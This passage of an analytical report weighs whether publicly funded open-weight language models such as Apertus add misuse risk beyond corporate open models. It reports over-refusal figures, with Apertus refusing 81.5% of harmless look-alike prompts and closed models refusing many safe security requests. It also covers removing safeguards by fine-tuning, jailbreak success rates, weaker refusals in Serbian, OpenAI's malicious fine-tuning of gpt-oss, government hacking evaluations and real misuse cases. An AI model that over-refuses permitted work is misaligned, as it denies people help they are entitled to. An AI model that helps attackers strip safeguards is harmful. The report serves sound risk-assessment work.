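| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.0 | 81.9 | 3.9 |

Before post-training, Apertus and K2-V2, an earlier model from the K2 family, score almost the same. After it, K2-V2 is 17 points ahead, so better post-training probably accounts for most of its advantage. Qwen already leads Apertus before post-training, so post-training cannot explain that lead unless Alibaba included exercises like those used in post-training in the main training run, as many companies now do.

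Many of the 10.6 million examples in EuroLLM's post-training data came with written-out reasoning. The developers removed all of it, which probably lowered the model's mathematics scores. The Apertus team kept such reasoning, but in one experiment with the smaller model, about a quarter of the reasoning passages became repetitive and never reached an answer, which lowered the model's instruction-following scores.

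### Public models that do better

K2-V2 shows that a public model can be less than two years behind corporate open weights. It beats Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 and comes within about 4 points of it on GPQA. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model was comparable to GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 after only simple fine-tuning. Chinese companies had released those two models a few months earlier, in the summer of 2025.

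K2 Think V2, a version trained for longer reasoning, scores far higher than Apertus. With thinking turned on for both models, it scored 59.6% on GPQA and Apertus 70B scored 30.1%. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, K2 Think V2 scored 74.6% and Apertus 70B scored 21.7%.

K2-V2's results are uneven, however. In the same tests with thinking off, it scored only 31.1% on IFEval, which measures whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as avoiding a certain word. It also scored 54.4% on a set of school science questions, about the same as on the much harder GPQA. The school science score is implausibly low as a measure of knowledge, so the marking software may have failed to recognise some of its answers. Gemma 4 beat K2-V2 on all three main tests.

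The newer K2-Horizon might be closer to the best corporate models, but the K2 Team's own tests don't show whether it is, because they left out Kimi K3.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus is also an exception. It is the best in its class at following instructions, scoring 87.1% on IFEval against 84.3% for Qwen3.5 9B and 75.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also leads on two related tests, though by only one point on one of them. Its gap with Qwen is much smaller on multilingual tests than on English ones. The 70-billion-parameter version trails Gemma 4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5 27B on IFEval.

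South Korea's state-backed models are closer to the corporate leaders than most European ones appear to be. The government runs a competition that gives teams computing support and eliminates the weakest. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (Lee, 2026) describes the second round, which ended in August 2026. The next table compares the highest and lowest scores among the four teams with the scores of corporate open models from July and August. All the scores are from version 4 of the Intelligence Index; version 5 scores are much lower because its tests are harder. Kimi K3's score comes from Artificial Analysis.

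| Model | Kind | Index score, version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Corporate | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Corporate | 53 |
| GLM-5.2 | Corporate | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Corporate | 52 |
| Motif 3 | State-backed | 47 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | State-backed | 31 |

Motif 3 was 10 points behind Kimi K3, and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 was 26 behind. Motif 3 is a poor guide to what the programme will publish next, because the government eliminated its developer in the same round. Officials gave more weight to practical use than to test scores.

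The South Korean science ministry called Motif 3 the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China. If that is right, no Indian or Japanese model, government-backed or not, had scored above 47 on the index by August. They would all have been at least 5 points behind Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that many people could run at home.

The index uses mainly English text, as 이 objects, so it could undervalue Korean models. However, 서 (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*, reports that foreign models came first in all seven areas when researchers at Seoul National University gave Korean and foreign models 9,396 questions in Korean. Most of the winners were closed, but the freely available Gemma 4 31B came first in following instructions, with 85.0% against 76.6% for the best Korean model. The researchers used older Korean models, such as SK Telecom's A.X 4.0. According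 to 안 and 서, the company's latest model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters and averaged 32 points higher than A.X K1 over 14 tests.

### Models that start from corporate weights

A public model built on Llama or Qwen starts out as capable as that parent model, because the parent's weights already contain the results of the company's main training run. The public model's developers don't have to repeat that run, and any lead or lag relative to the parent comes from their further training.

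A public team with a modest budget can lead on one skill without training a strong base model itself. The first K2-Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Its developers trained that model to reason and added software that plans and compares several attempts at an answer. *K2-Think* (2025) describes the result as the top open-source system on difficult mathematics tests at the time.

Further training can also damage skills. Xu and colleagues measured Apertus 70B after each stage of post-training. The last stage raised its average over 37 tests from 55.3% to 61.2%, but its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, fell from 75.2% to 66.7%. Adapting a Llama or Qwen model to a new language could similarly improve it in that language and make it worse at something else.

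How far such a model lags behind the newest corporate weights depends mainly on the age of the model it was built on. The version of SEA-LION based on Qwen3-32B started from a model that Alibaba released in April 2025, and Alibaba has since published several better ones. AI Singapore could make up most of that lag by starting again from a newer Qwen. To catch up similarly, the Apertus team would need far more computing power or would have to give up training its own base model.

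### How general the premise is

Premise 1 holds if, for each public model, at least one corporate open model is stronger. It can hold even though not every corporate open model beats every public one, as Nemotron's scores show. On general ability, the premise holds for Apertus, EuroLLM, K2-V2 and the two South Korean models in the table. It also holds at small sizes, where Qwen3.5 9B is far ahead of Apertus 8B on most tests. Among the models here, the premise is still in doubt only for K2-Horizon.

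The size of the lag, however, varies widely between models. It was about two years for Apertus but only a few months for K2-V2, according to K2-V2's developers, and a model built on a recent Qwen may have almost none. The lag could also shrink as governments spend more. OpenEuroLLM has started training a model with 32 billion parameters, and the European Commission wants one with more than 400 billion. A government that relies on premise 1 therefore has to check it for each model shortly before release, by comparing the model with the best corporate model of similar size and with the largest corporate models.

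## Whether a weaker model is also weaker at dangerous tasks

Premise 2 is that a model that is weaker in general is also weaker at dangerous tasks. This is plausible because most harmful tasks draw on ordinary skills. Finding a flaw in a bank's software takes much the same ability as repairing it, and a model that is poor at chemistry is unlikely to be a good guide to chemical weapons. But a model that is weaker on average could still be strong at a particular dangerous task, so it needs to be tested on those tasks directly. Xu and colleagues describe the tests they did on Apertus 1.5, who helped and what they found.

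### How the Swiss team tested Apertus

Users can train an open model to stop refusing requests, so the Swiss team removed the safeguards from a copy of each release candidate and tested it alongside the original. If that copy can't help an attacker, it matters much less whether the original's refusals hold.

The team treated these tests differently from ordinary benchmarks. A single risk that was both likely and severe could block the release, however well the model performed in other areas. The formula for added risk works the same way.

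Testers questioned the models by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian, written in Cyrillic, because many people in Switzerland use it and there is relatively little training text in it. They played a malicious user who pretends to have an innocent interest, over several turns and conversations with the unaltered models.

Three outside organisations had early access, including to the stripped copies. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil protection office, was to examine help with weapons. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland examined hacking, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus was to assess the overall risk.

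| Area | Compared with | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that one person could make at home | A quick web search | Stripped copies gave realistic-looking answers, but none was sufficient alone or went beyond what is on the web |
| Military and other dual-use knowledge | No stated baseline | Nothing useful, even from stripped copies |
| Sexual abuse, including of children | Stripped models of the same size | Stripped copies complied no better |
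| Hacking | Other common open-weight models | Limited usefulness, significantly below the others |

The team also tested propaganda in smaller languages, where a public model's language skills could give it an advantage. For the abuse tests, it based the requests on published decisions of the Swiss Supreme Court, so that each matched clearly illegal conduct.

Orange Cyberdefense found that Apertus was not reliable enough to automate attacks because it did not consistently keep to required output formats. An automated attack passes the model's output to other programs, so one malformed command can make it fail. Artificialy's complaint that Apertus struggles with multi-step tasks is consistent with this finding.

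But this weakness may not last. On a test of calling software tools correctly, the larger Apertus rose from 58.0% to 70.1% between versions 1.0 and 1.5, coming within 1.5 points of Llama 3.3 70B. An outsider could train it further on the same skill. A model that fails at hacking because it formats commands badly is easier to improve than one that doesn't understand the target.

### What the evaluation leaves open

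The weapons finding is the strongest of the four because its baseline is web search, so a further test against Qwen or Llama is unnecessary. However, it covers only the cases the team tried, and the threat model excludes biological and nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues reason that an attacker at home would lack the specialised equipment for biological weapons and could not obtain or assemble the components of nuclear ones. They consider tests for these weapons important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized one.

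That reasoning is about the attacker and works for a lone amateur, but a trained biologist with access to a laboratory already has the equipment. Whether Apertus could help that person depends on its knowledge of biology, which the team's manual tests were not designed to measure. The team's table of risks nevertheless lists the whole weapons category, including biological and nuclear weapons, as evaluated.

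The tests also show only what Apertus can do once it stops refusing. A capable attacker might also fine-tune it on hacking exercises or chemistry problems, but the Swiss team doesn't describe any such training. The extra training might change little in a model this far behind, but its effect is unknown without a test.

Outsiders can't check the findings in detail. The team reasonably withheld its criteria because a list of what makes an answer useful to a criminal would itself help criminals, and it offers a fuller review on request. But the published account omits the number of test cases, the scores and the margin of error for the manual tests, and it doesn't name the "other common open-weight models" that did better at hacking. "Significantly below" could mean a large gap or a modest one. The appendix on the tests attributes the hacking result to Orange Cyberdefense but attributes no finding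 to Spiez Laboratory.

Refusals were also less frequent in Serbian than in the other languages. The team decided that this did not affect the release. For the weapons tests, that reasoning is sound, because a model that can't provide useful help does little damage when it fails to refuse.

### Hazardous knowledge in numbers

The evaluation includes one numerical measure of dangerous knowledge, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions called WMDP. The questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security, and correct answers could indicate knowledge useful for attacks. Guessing earns 25%. Base models give the most informative scores because developers have not yet trained them to refuse. The next table shows these scores beside the same models' scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge.

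| Base model | Kind | WMDP | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | Public | 52.5 | 36.8 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Public | 53.2 | 38.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Public | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| K2-V2 70B | Public | 59.2 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Corporate | 54.3 | 36.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | Corporate | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Corporate | 63.7 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Corporate | 70.0 | 78.0 |

These figures support premise 2. All four public models score below the small Qwen3.5 9B. The models rank in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order.

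But the public models are closer to the corporate ones on hazardous knowledge than on general knowledge. The larger Apertus trails Qwen3.5 27B by 34 points on MMLU-Pro and by only 14 on WMDP. Part of the difference arises because random guessing scores higher on WMDP than on MMLU-Pro.

The correction used earlier for GPQA, with each test's own guessing rate, removes most of that effect. The corrected scores are about 41% for Apertus and 60% for Qwen on WMDP, and 38% and 76% on MMLU-Pro. Apertus therefore scores about two-thirds as high as Qwen on hazardous knowledge, but only half as high on the general test. One likely reason is that MMLU-Pro rewards step-by-step reasoning, while the team's version of WMDP only checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Weaker models pick up facts more easily than reasoning. A two-year lag in general ability could therefore overstate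 the lag in knowledge of dangerous subjects.

WMDP is also weaker evidence for premise 2 than the correlation suggests. The Swiss team decided against deliberately lowering its models' scores because the test overlaps with general ability. Many questions cover science that any good student might know, so a model that knows more science will score higher whether or not it is more dangerous. The test also combines three fields, so a public model could lead in one while trailing overall. Finally, answering a question about a laboratory method is much easier than carrying out the method.

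The base-model scores are a safer guide to what the weights contain than the scores of the finished models, which appear to contradict them. After post-training, Qwen3.5 9B scores only 45.8% on WMDP and the smaller Apertus scores 53.5%, so the public model seems to know more. But this may be because the scoring method suits the finished Qwen badly, not because Alibaba removed the dangerous knowledge or taught Qwen to hide it. Qwen's score also fell from 58.0% to 39.0% on AGIEval, a set of harmless school and professional exams that the team scored partly in the same way as WMDP, by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers.

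### Capability and willingness

HarmBench, another test in the evaluation, measures how often a model carries out harmful requests. The Swiss team used both plain requests and prompts that people had written to get around refusals. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Finished model | Kind | HarmBench success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Public | 26.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Public | 29.1 |
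| Qwen3.5 9B | Corporate | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Corporate | 39.2 |

Harmful requests succeed about 17 times as often with the smaller Apertus as with Qwen3.5 9B. Yet Qwen's base model knows considerably more about dangerous subjects. The results don't conflict, because WMDP mainly measures capability, meaning what a model could contribute if it cooperated, and HarmBench mainly measures willingness, meaning how often it cooperates. A rough formula connects them:

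chance of a useful answer ≈ willingness × capability

The next table applies it to the two small models. Willingness comes from HarmBench, and capability comes from the base models' WMDP scores, corrected for guessing. The calculation assumes that a stripped copy always cooperates.

| Model | As released | Stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.265 × 0.38 ≈ 0.10 | 1 × 0.38 = 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.016 × 0.52 ≈ 0.01 | 1 × 0.52 = 0.52 |

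These are not real success rates, because the two tests cover different requests and a HarmBench success depends partly on whether the model can produce what the user asked for. But they show how the order can reverse. Apertus looks about ten times as dangerous as Qwen when both are tested as released, but Qwen is the better tool for harmful tasks once somebody has removed the refusals from both. Removing them multiplies Apertus's figure by about four and Qwen's by more than 60, so testing models as released is most misleading for those with the strongest refusals.

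Making a model refuse harmful requests reliably is also difficult. The smaller Apertus complied with 1.3% of plain harmful requests but with 31.5% of the prompts written to get around refusals. It also refused most harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with its refusal rate rising from 3.6% after the first stage of post-training to 81.5% at the end. Some of those prompts arguably deserve a refusal, so the rise is more meaningful than the final figure.

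Companies face the same trade-off. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten leading closed and open-weight models on security requests of increasing risk, from analysing a vulnerable application to writing a working attack on it. Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. If a government made its own model refuse as firmly, the model could be less useful to the people who defend hospitals and power stations, and anyone with the weights could still remove the refusals.

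### Whether weak refusals matter when stripped rivals exist

Apertus's weak refusals hardly matter to a criminal who is ready to download and run a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Even if Apertus had stronger refusals, such a person could still use a more capable corporate model with its safeguards already disabled. Xu and colleagues accept this, and describe Apertus's limited ability, rather than its training to refuse, as the main defence against its malicious use.

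Refusals matter more for people who would never look for a copy with the refusals removed. Someone might ask for something harmful on impulse, in a chatbot that a school or a canton has built on Apertus. Their realistic alternative is another chatbot, which would probably refuse more firmly. Refusals also protect users from bad advice. The release candidates consistently warned people about harmful health claims, except in Serbian. But these risks come more from the hosted service than from the published weights, and the service's operator can add filters or suspend users.

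OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B as a base model in December 2026. The consortium says the model has not been aligned or safety-filtered and has "no refusal behaviour". It warns against using Prelude as a chatbot without further training and safety measures.

Prelude has not been trained to refuse requests, but neither has any other base model, and companies publish those too, including Llama 3.1 8B. Prelude also cannot hold a conversation, so it is less convenient for a casual criminal than a chatbot whose refusal training has been removed. How much risk it adds depends on its capability. OpenEuroLLM describes it as broadly competitive in English with fully open models of similar size, a group that trails Qwen3.5 9B by a long way. The announcement reports results in many languages but no test of dangerous knowledge. Such a test would be unusually simple, because evaluators would not need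 to remove refusal training first.

OpenEuroLLM promised a post-trained version within weeks. That version will probably refuse more requests, but it may also be more useful to criminals, since post-training teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to decline some of them. The consortium would have to remove its refusals and test it again, because the refusals alone wouldn't prove that the new version is safer to publish.

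### OpenAI's worst-case test of 2025

OpenAI ran the most thorough earlier test of marginal risk before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model family, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as possible. Much stronger open models have since appeared, so the results are out of date, but the method is still useful.

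The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and its scores on general tests such as GPQA did not drop. They then went further than the Swiss team and trained copies to be better at harmful work. One copy practised biology tasks with a web browser, and another practised on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions.

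They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what a determined user might get from a closed model.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, though often only slightly. It was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek at spotting errors in written procedures. On new questions about procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not online, it beat all the open rivals by a statistically significant margin. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, helped run four more tests, on which gpt-oss averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek with a browser. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 on only one, by a single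 point.

The extra training did little to improve gpt-oss at hacking, and no version did better than o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. The failures mostly came from general faults, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, which practice on hacking puzzles did not fix. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones at least once. That many attempts might be acceptable for someone searching code in private, but an intruder on a live network would risk discovery.

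Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was already available. It outscored every open rival on some biology tests, so the study did not show that existing open models were at least as capable on every task. OpenAI judged the difference small enough to accept and released the model, though the researchers warned that a series of small steps could still reach a dangerous level.

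OpenAI also gave gpt-oss special training and a browser but did not train the other open models in the same way, so the measured lead was probably too large. When the researchers tested the release version of gpt-oss without a browser, another open model scored at or near its level on most biology tests.

OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but the model still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Public teams that remove some dangerous text from their training data would evidently still have to test what the model learned.

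### Newer tests of the leading open models

Government institutes have since tested stronger corporate models, mainly on hacking. Their results show how closely hacking skill follows general ability and how much the baseline has risen.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the method behind the UK estimate that leading open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited a data analyst with no security background, and the hardest needed ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model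 almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model even when it was released.

DeepSeek was close to the leaders on short hacking tasks but well behind on a long attack. AISI cautions that a model may stall in the network because it can't sustain a long plan, not because it lacks knowledge of security.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a mismatch in the other direction. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but at hacking it was similar to one from February 2026, which put its hacking ability about two months ahead of its general ability.

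Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than its general scores would suggest. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two agencies' joint tests of the model. One of them, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a known flaw. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, by contrast, the best open-weight model was only three points behind the best closed one. The scales differ, but the contrast is large enough to matter.

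Across these tests, hacking ability broadly follows general ability, but it can be months ahead or behind. How much this matters for premise 2 depends on how far the public model lags. Apertus is roughly two years behind, so even if its hacking ability were two months ahead of its general ability, it would not come near the best corporate models. If a public model is only a few months behind, as K2-V2 reportedly was, its developers would have to test hacking directly to find out whether it also trails there.

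AISI says the safeguards of these corporate models largely did not impede its tests, and TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation. So a weak public model with weak refusals is not unusually willing to attempt dangerous tasks either, at least for hacking.

A company can also deliberately make a model worse at one dangerous task. Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If other companies did the same, a publicly funded model whose developers did not could become better at hacking than the strongest open model overall.

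This has not happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched one of Anthropic's closed models from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network. Whatever Moonshot removed, a public model would have to exceed Kimi's remaining ability to add anything for an attacker who can run Kimi.

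In biology, it is easier to imagine a weaker model being better at dangerous tasks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites several studies in which filtering the training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, although OpenAI's milder attempt had no such effect. A public model trained on unfiltered text could therefore know more about a dangerous pathogen than a stronger corporate model trained on filtered text. It would add capability only if it also beat every unfiltered corporate model already available, and Apertus appears to be a long way from doing so, judging by Qwen's WMDP scores.

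AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking results, and the Swiss manual tests do not cover biology. Biology is therefore the largest gap in the evidence for premise 2.

### What would establish task-wise dominance

Existing tests cover too few tasks and types of attacker to show that one model matches or beats another at every dangerous task. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, observes that most tests of dangerous capabilities belong to a single company, cover a single skill or produce results that can't be combined into one profile. Even if Apertus scored below Qwen on one hacking test and below Llama on one biology test, other dangerous tasks would remain unmeasured.

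In a convincing study, independent specialists would settle the list of tasks before seeing any results. For Apertus, the list would have to include biology and the languages in which the model is strong. For each task, evaluators would strip the public model and its corporate rivals, both small and large, train them all on the same examples, and give them the same tools and computing budget. This would combine the Swiss team's stripped comparisons with the harmful training in OpenAI's study, and would extend that training to the rivals, which OpenAI did not do.

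The evaluators would also need enough attempts to put an upper limit on the true difference between the public model's success rate, S, and the best rival's, B. If the measured difference has a standard error SE, the 95% upper limit is approximately:

(S − B) + 1.645 × SE

If the public model succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts and the rival in 40 of 100, the upper limit on the public model's lead is about −0.21, strong evidence that the public model is worse. If both succeed in 30 of 100, the limit is about +0.11, so the public model might still be 11 points better. With 1,000 attempts each, that limit falls to about 0.03. Confirming a large lag therefore takes far fewer attempts than resolving a near-tie. No number of tests can prove that two models are exactly equal, so evaluators would have to state in advance how large a lead they would accept.

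A model that fails every attempt at a task in testing may still succeed occasionally. If it fails all of n attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 100 failures, that limit is 3%. AISI gave most models ten attempts at its simulated company network, and the exact limit after ten failures is 26%. A success rate of one in a thousand could matter for a weapon that might kill many people, and evaluators would need about 3,000 failures in a row to rule it out. That many attempts are practical for hacking puzzles, which computers can run and mark, but not for laboratory work.

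For such tasks, evaluators could instead give one group of volunteers the public model and another group a stripped corporate model, then ask both groups to complete harmless tasks that need the same skills. This would measure uplift more directly than WMDP does, because the volunteers would have to find the useful answers, recognise the wrong ones and act on them. It would also show whether a model's better command of a language makes up for weaker science. The groups would have to be large, because people's skills vary much more than a model's performance does between runs.

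The Swiss team could release the number of cases in each area, the names of the rival models and each model's scores by language while keeping its criteria and any dangerous questions secret. Spiez Laboratory or AISI could hold the questions and run the same tests on the next public model, so OpenEuroLLM would not have to write its own.

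## What criminals and rival states could gain

Premise 3 is that the actors people fear can get and use the stronger corporate models. Anyone with an internet connection can download Qwen or Kimi, but using them takes hardware and skill, and a teenager with a laptop has far less of both than a defence ministry. An attacker's main obstacle may also be something no model supplies, such as a laboratory or a controlled chemical. A public model adds risk only if it helps attackers overcome an obstacle that the corporate models leave in place.

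### Describing an attacker

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project by James Zhang at Tsinghua University, describes attackers by six attributes, each with four or five levels. Zhang proposed this scheme because developers describe attackers unevenly. Of twelve companies with published safety policies, four did not describe attackers in connection with hacking or weapons of mass destruction. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published nothing on the subject.

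Zhang works through two examples, a radicalised microbiologist and a small gang of hackers.

| Attribute | Lone microbiologist | Five-person gang |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Can run a model on their own hardware | Can build software around a model |
| Knowledge of the subject | Graduate training | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | Works alone | Informal leadership |
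| Equipment | Shared university laboratory | Hacking tools and servers under the gang's control |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week |

The microbiologist and the gang might both pass for "moderately capable", but they need different things from a model. The microbiologist already knows the science, so Zhang expects a model to help mainly with planning and logistics. The gang knows little about its target and would want a model to supply that knowledge quickly.

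### Lone individuals

Most people acting alone can't afford to run the largest models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs roughly $40,000, so holding the weights takes at least 18 processors, which cost about $720,000. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. A user could run a large model from cheaper memory, but very slowly.

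Premise 3 therefore fails for lone attackers if "the stronger models" means the largest ones, but it holds for smaller models such as Qwen3.5 9B, which is stronger than Apertus and runs on a good laptop. Apertus looks like a particularly poor choice for the microbiologist, since multi-step work is one of its known weaknesses.

Zhang's profile is unclear about the microbiologist's AI skill. The rating is for someone who runs models independently, but the description is of someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots. Someone with so little experience would not strip a model's safeguards and might not manage to install a stripped copy. They would depend on a website or app that somebody else runs, and the operator of an illicit service has little reason to choose a weak publicly funded model over Qwen.

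People without scientific training lack both knowledge and equipment, and strong models can now provide some of the knowledge. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices access to several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. These novices answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only web search. The early-2024 studies that found no significant advantage over the internet are therefore a poor guide to the best current models.

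The trial doesn't show that a public model would have the same effect. Participants used several of the strongest closed models of their time, while the Swiss testers found that even stripped copies of Apertus offered no more help with home-made weapons than the web. The trial also tested knowledge, not laboratory work. Zhang draws on research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that a lack of hands-on skill, which is hard to pass on in writing, has held back weapons programmes. A novice with a better chatbot still has to acquire that skill and the materials.

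### Organised criminals

At the upper end of its budget, Zhang's gang could buy the processors for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it could rent them for much less. It has a week at most, so it is unlikely to spend it improving a weak model when stripped copies of stronger ones are available. Larger groups have more time and can employ specialists, so they could use the strongest corporate models even more easily.

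Cost could make a weaker model attractive when a gang can try the same thing many times. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they had a larger budget of tokens. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, using invented figures, that a large model succeeds 5% of the time at €0.20 per attempt, while a small public model succeeds 1% of the time at €0.01. For €1, a gang gets five attempts with the large model and a 23% chance of at least one success, or 100 attempts with the small model and a 63% chance. The small model is better in this case, provided that the gang can tell which attempt worked and failures do it no harm.

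But the gang could also use a small corporate model. If that model cost the same €0.01 per attempt and succeeded 2% of the time, the gang would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A public model adds something only if it offers more success per euro than every corporate model, including the small ones. Evaluators who give every model the same number of attempts, regardless of cost, could miss such a model.

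### Reasons to choose a weaker model

Apart from cost, an attacker might have several reasons to prefer a public model that performs worse on tests:

- Small size lets people run a model on a laptop or phone, but companies publish small models too.
- Offline use hides a person's activity from any company. Every open-weight model allows this. It also lets users avoid the labels that hosted services add to mark text and images as machine-made, and Tse and colleagues note that people can strip out labelling built into the weights as well.
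- A permissive licence matters to a business that fears a lawsuit, but a fraudster has already decided to break the law. Many of the leading corporate models also have permissive licences.
- A national model may attract less suspicion. Some governments have barred DeepSeek from official devices, so an official who wants to misuse a model at work may find that the approved national one is the only one available. This risk comes from the government's decision to install the model, and exists whether or not the weights are public.
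- Trust could matter to a hostile government that suspects hidden behaviour in American or Chinese models. With a fully open model, its engineers can inspect the training data, although inspection can't guarantee that the model is safe to use.
- A familiar language can make a weaker model the better tool for fraud or propaganda.

Corporate models offer the first three advantages too. Language and trust are harder to dismiss because they depend on what public teams set out to do differently. Anyone who wants to stay hidden would also avoid the official download of Apertus, because it gives the Swiss team a record of who downloaded the model.

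### Documented misuse of open models

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) said there had not yet been widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. Smaller-scale misuse is well documented.

In July 2023, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals for writing fraudulent emails. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from the non-profit group EleutherAI. GPT-J was already two years old and far weaker than ChatGPT, so the seller apparently cared more about the lack of safeguards than about ability. By 2025, another security company, Cato Networks, had found newer products under the WormGPT name that used stronger corporate models, xAI's closed Grok and Mistral's open Mixtral.

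State-linked hackers have used corporate open weights too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malicious software called LameHug that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write commands for searching infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. The software reached Qwen through Hugging Face's servers, so the hackers were not running the model privately.

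None of these cases involved a public model. The closest is Stable Diffusion, the model family behind most of the computer-generated abuse images that Thiel and co-authors traced. Researchers at LMU Munich, a public university, helped develop it, but the company Stability AI supplied the computing power. When it came out in 2022, it was also among the strongest image models that anyone could download, so comparing it with existing open models would have offered little reassurance.

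The absence of public models from documented cases is weak evidence that criminals avoid them. Publishers can't see how people use downloaded weights, and investigators often can't tell which model wrote a message. Public models also have far fewer users than corporate open models. If they accounted for 1% of open-model use and criminals chose models in the same proportions as everyone else, ten documented cases would have about a 10% chance of including a public model.

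### States with strong AI programmes

China gains almost nothing from the weights of a typical public model. Its companies publish the strongest open weights in the world, and its armed forces and intelligence services can presumably use those models with help from their developers. A public model could still contain something of interest, such as unusual language data, but it would not give China general abilities it lacked.

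The usual counterexample is ChatBIT, a tool for handling intelligence and answering military questions. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers in China had built it by training an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body. They claimed in their paper that ChatBIT outperformed some other models but did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

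The case shows that a licence doesn't stop a foreign military. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues cite the case as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce. They conclude that the availability of the weights matters more than the legal restrictions on them. A public team that bans military use in its own licence can expect the same result.

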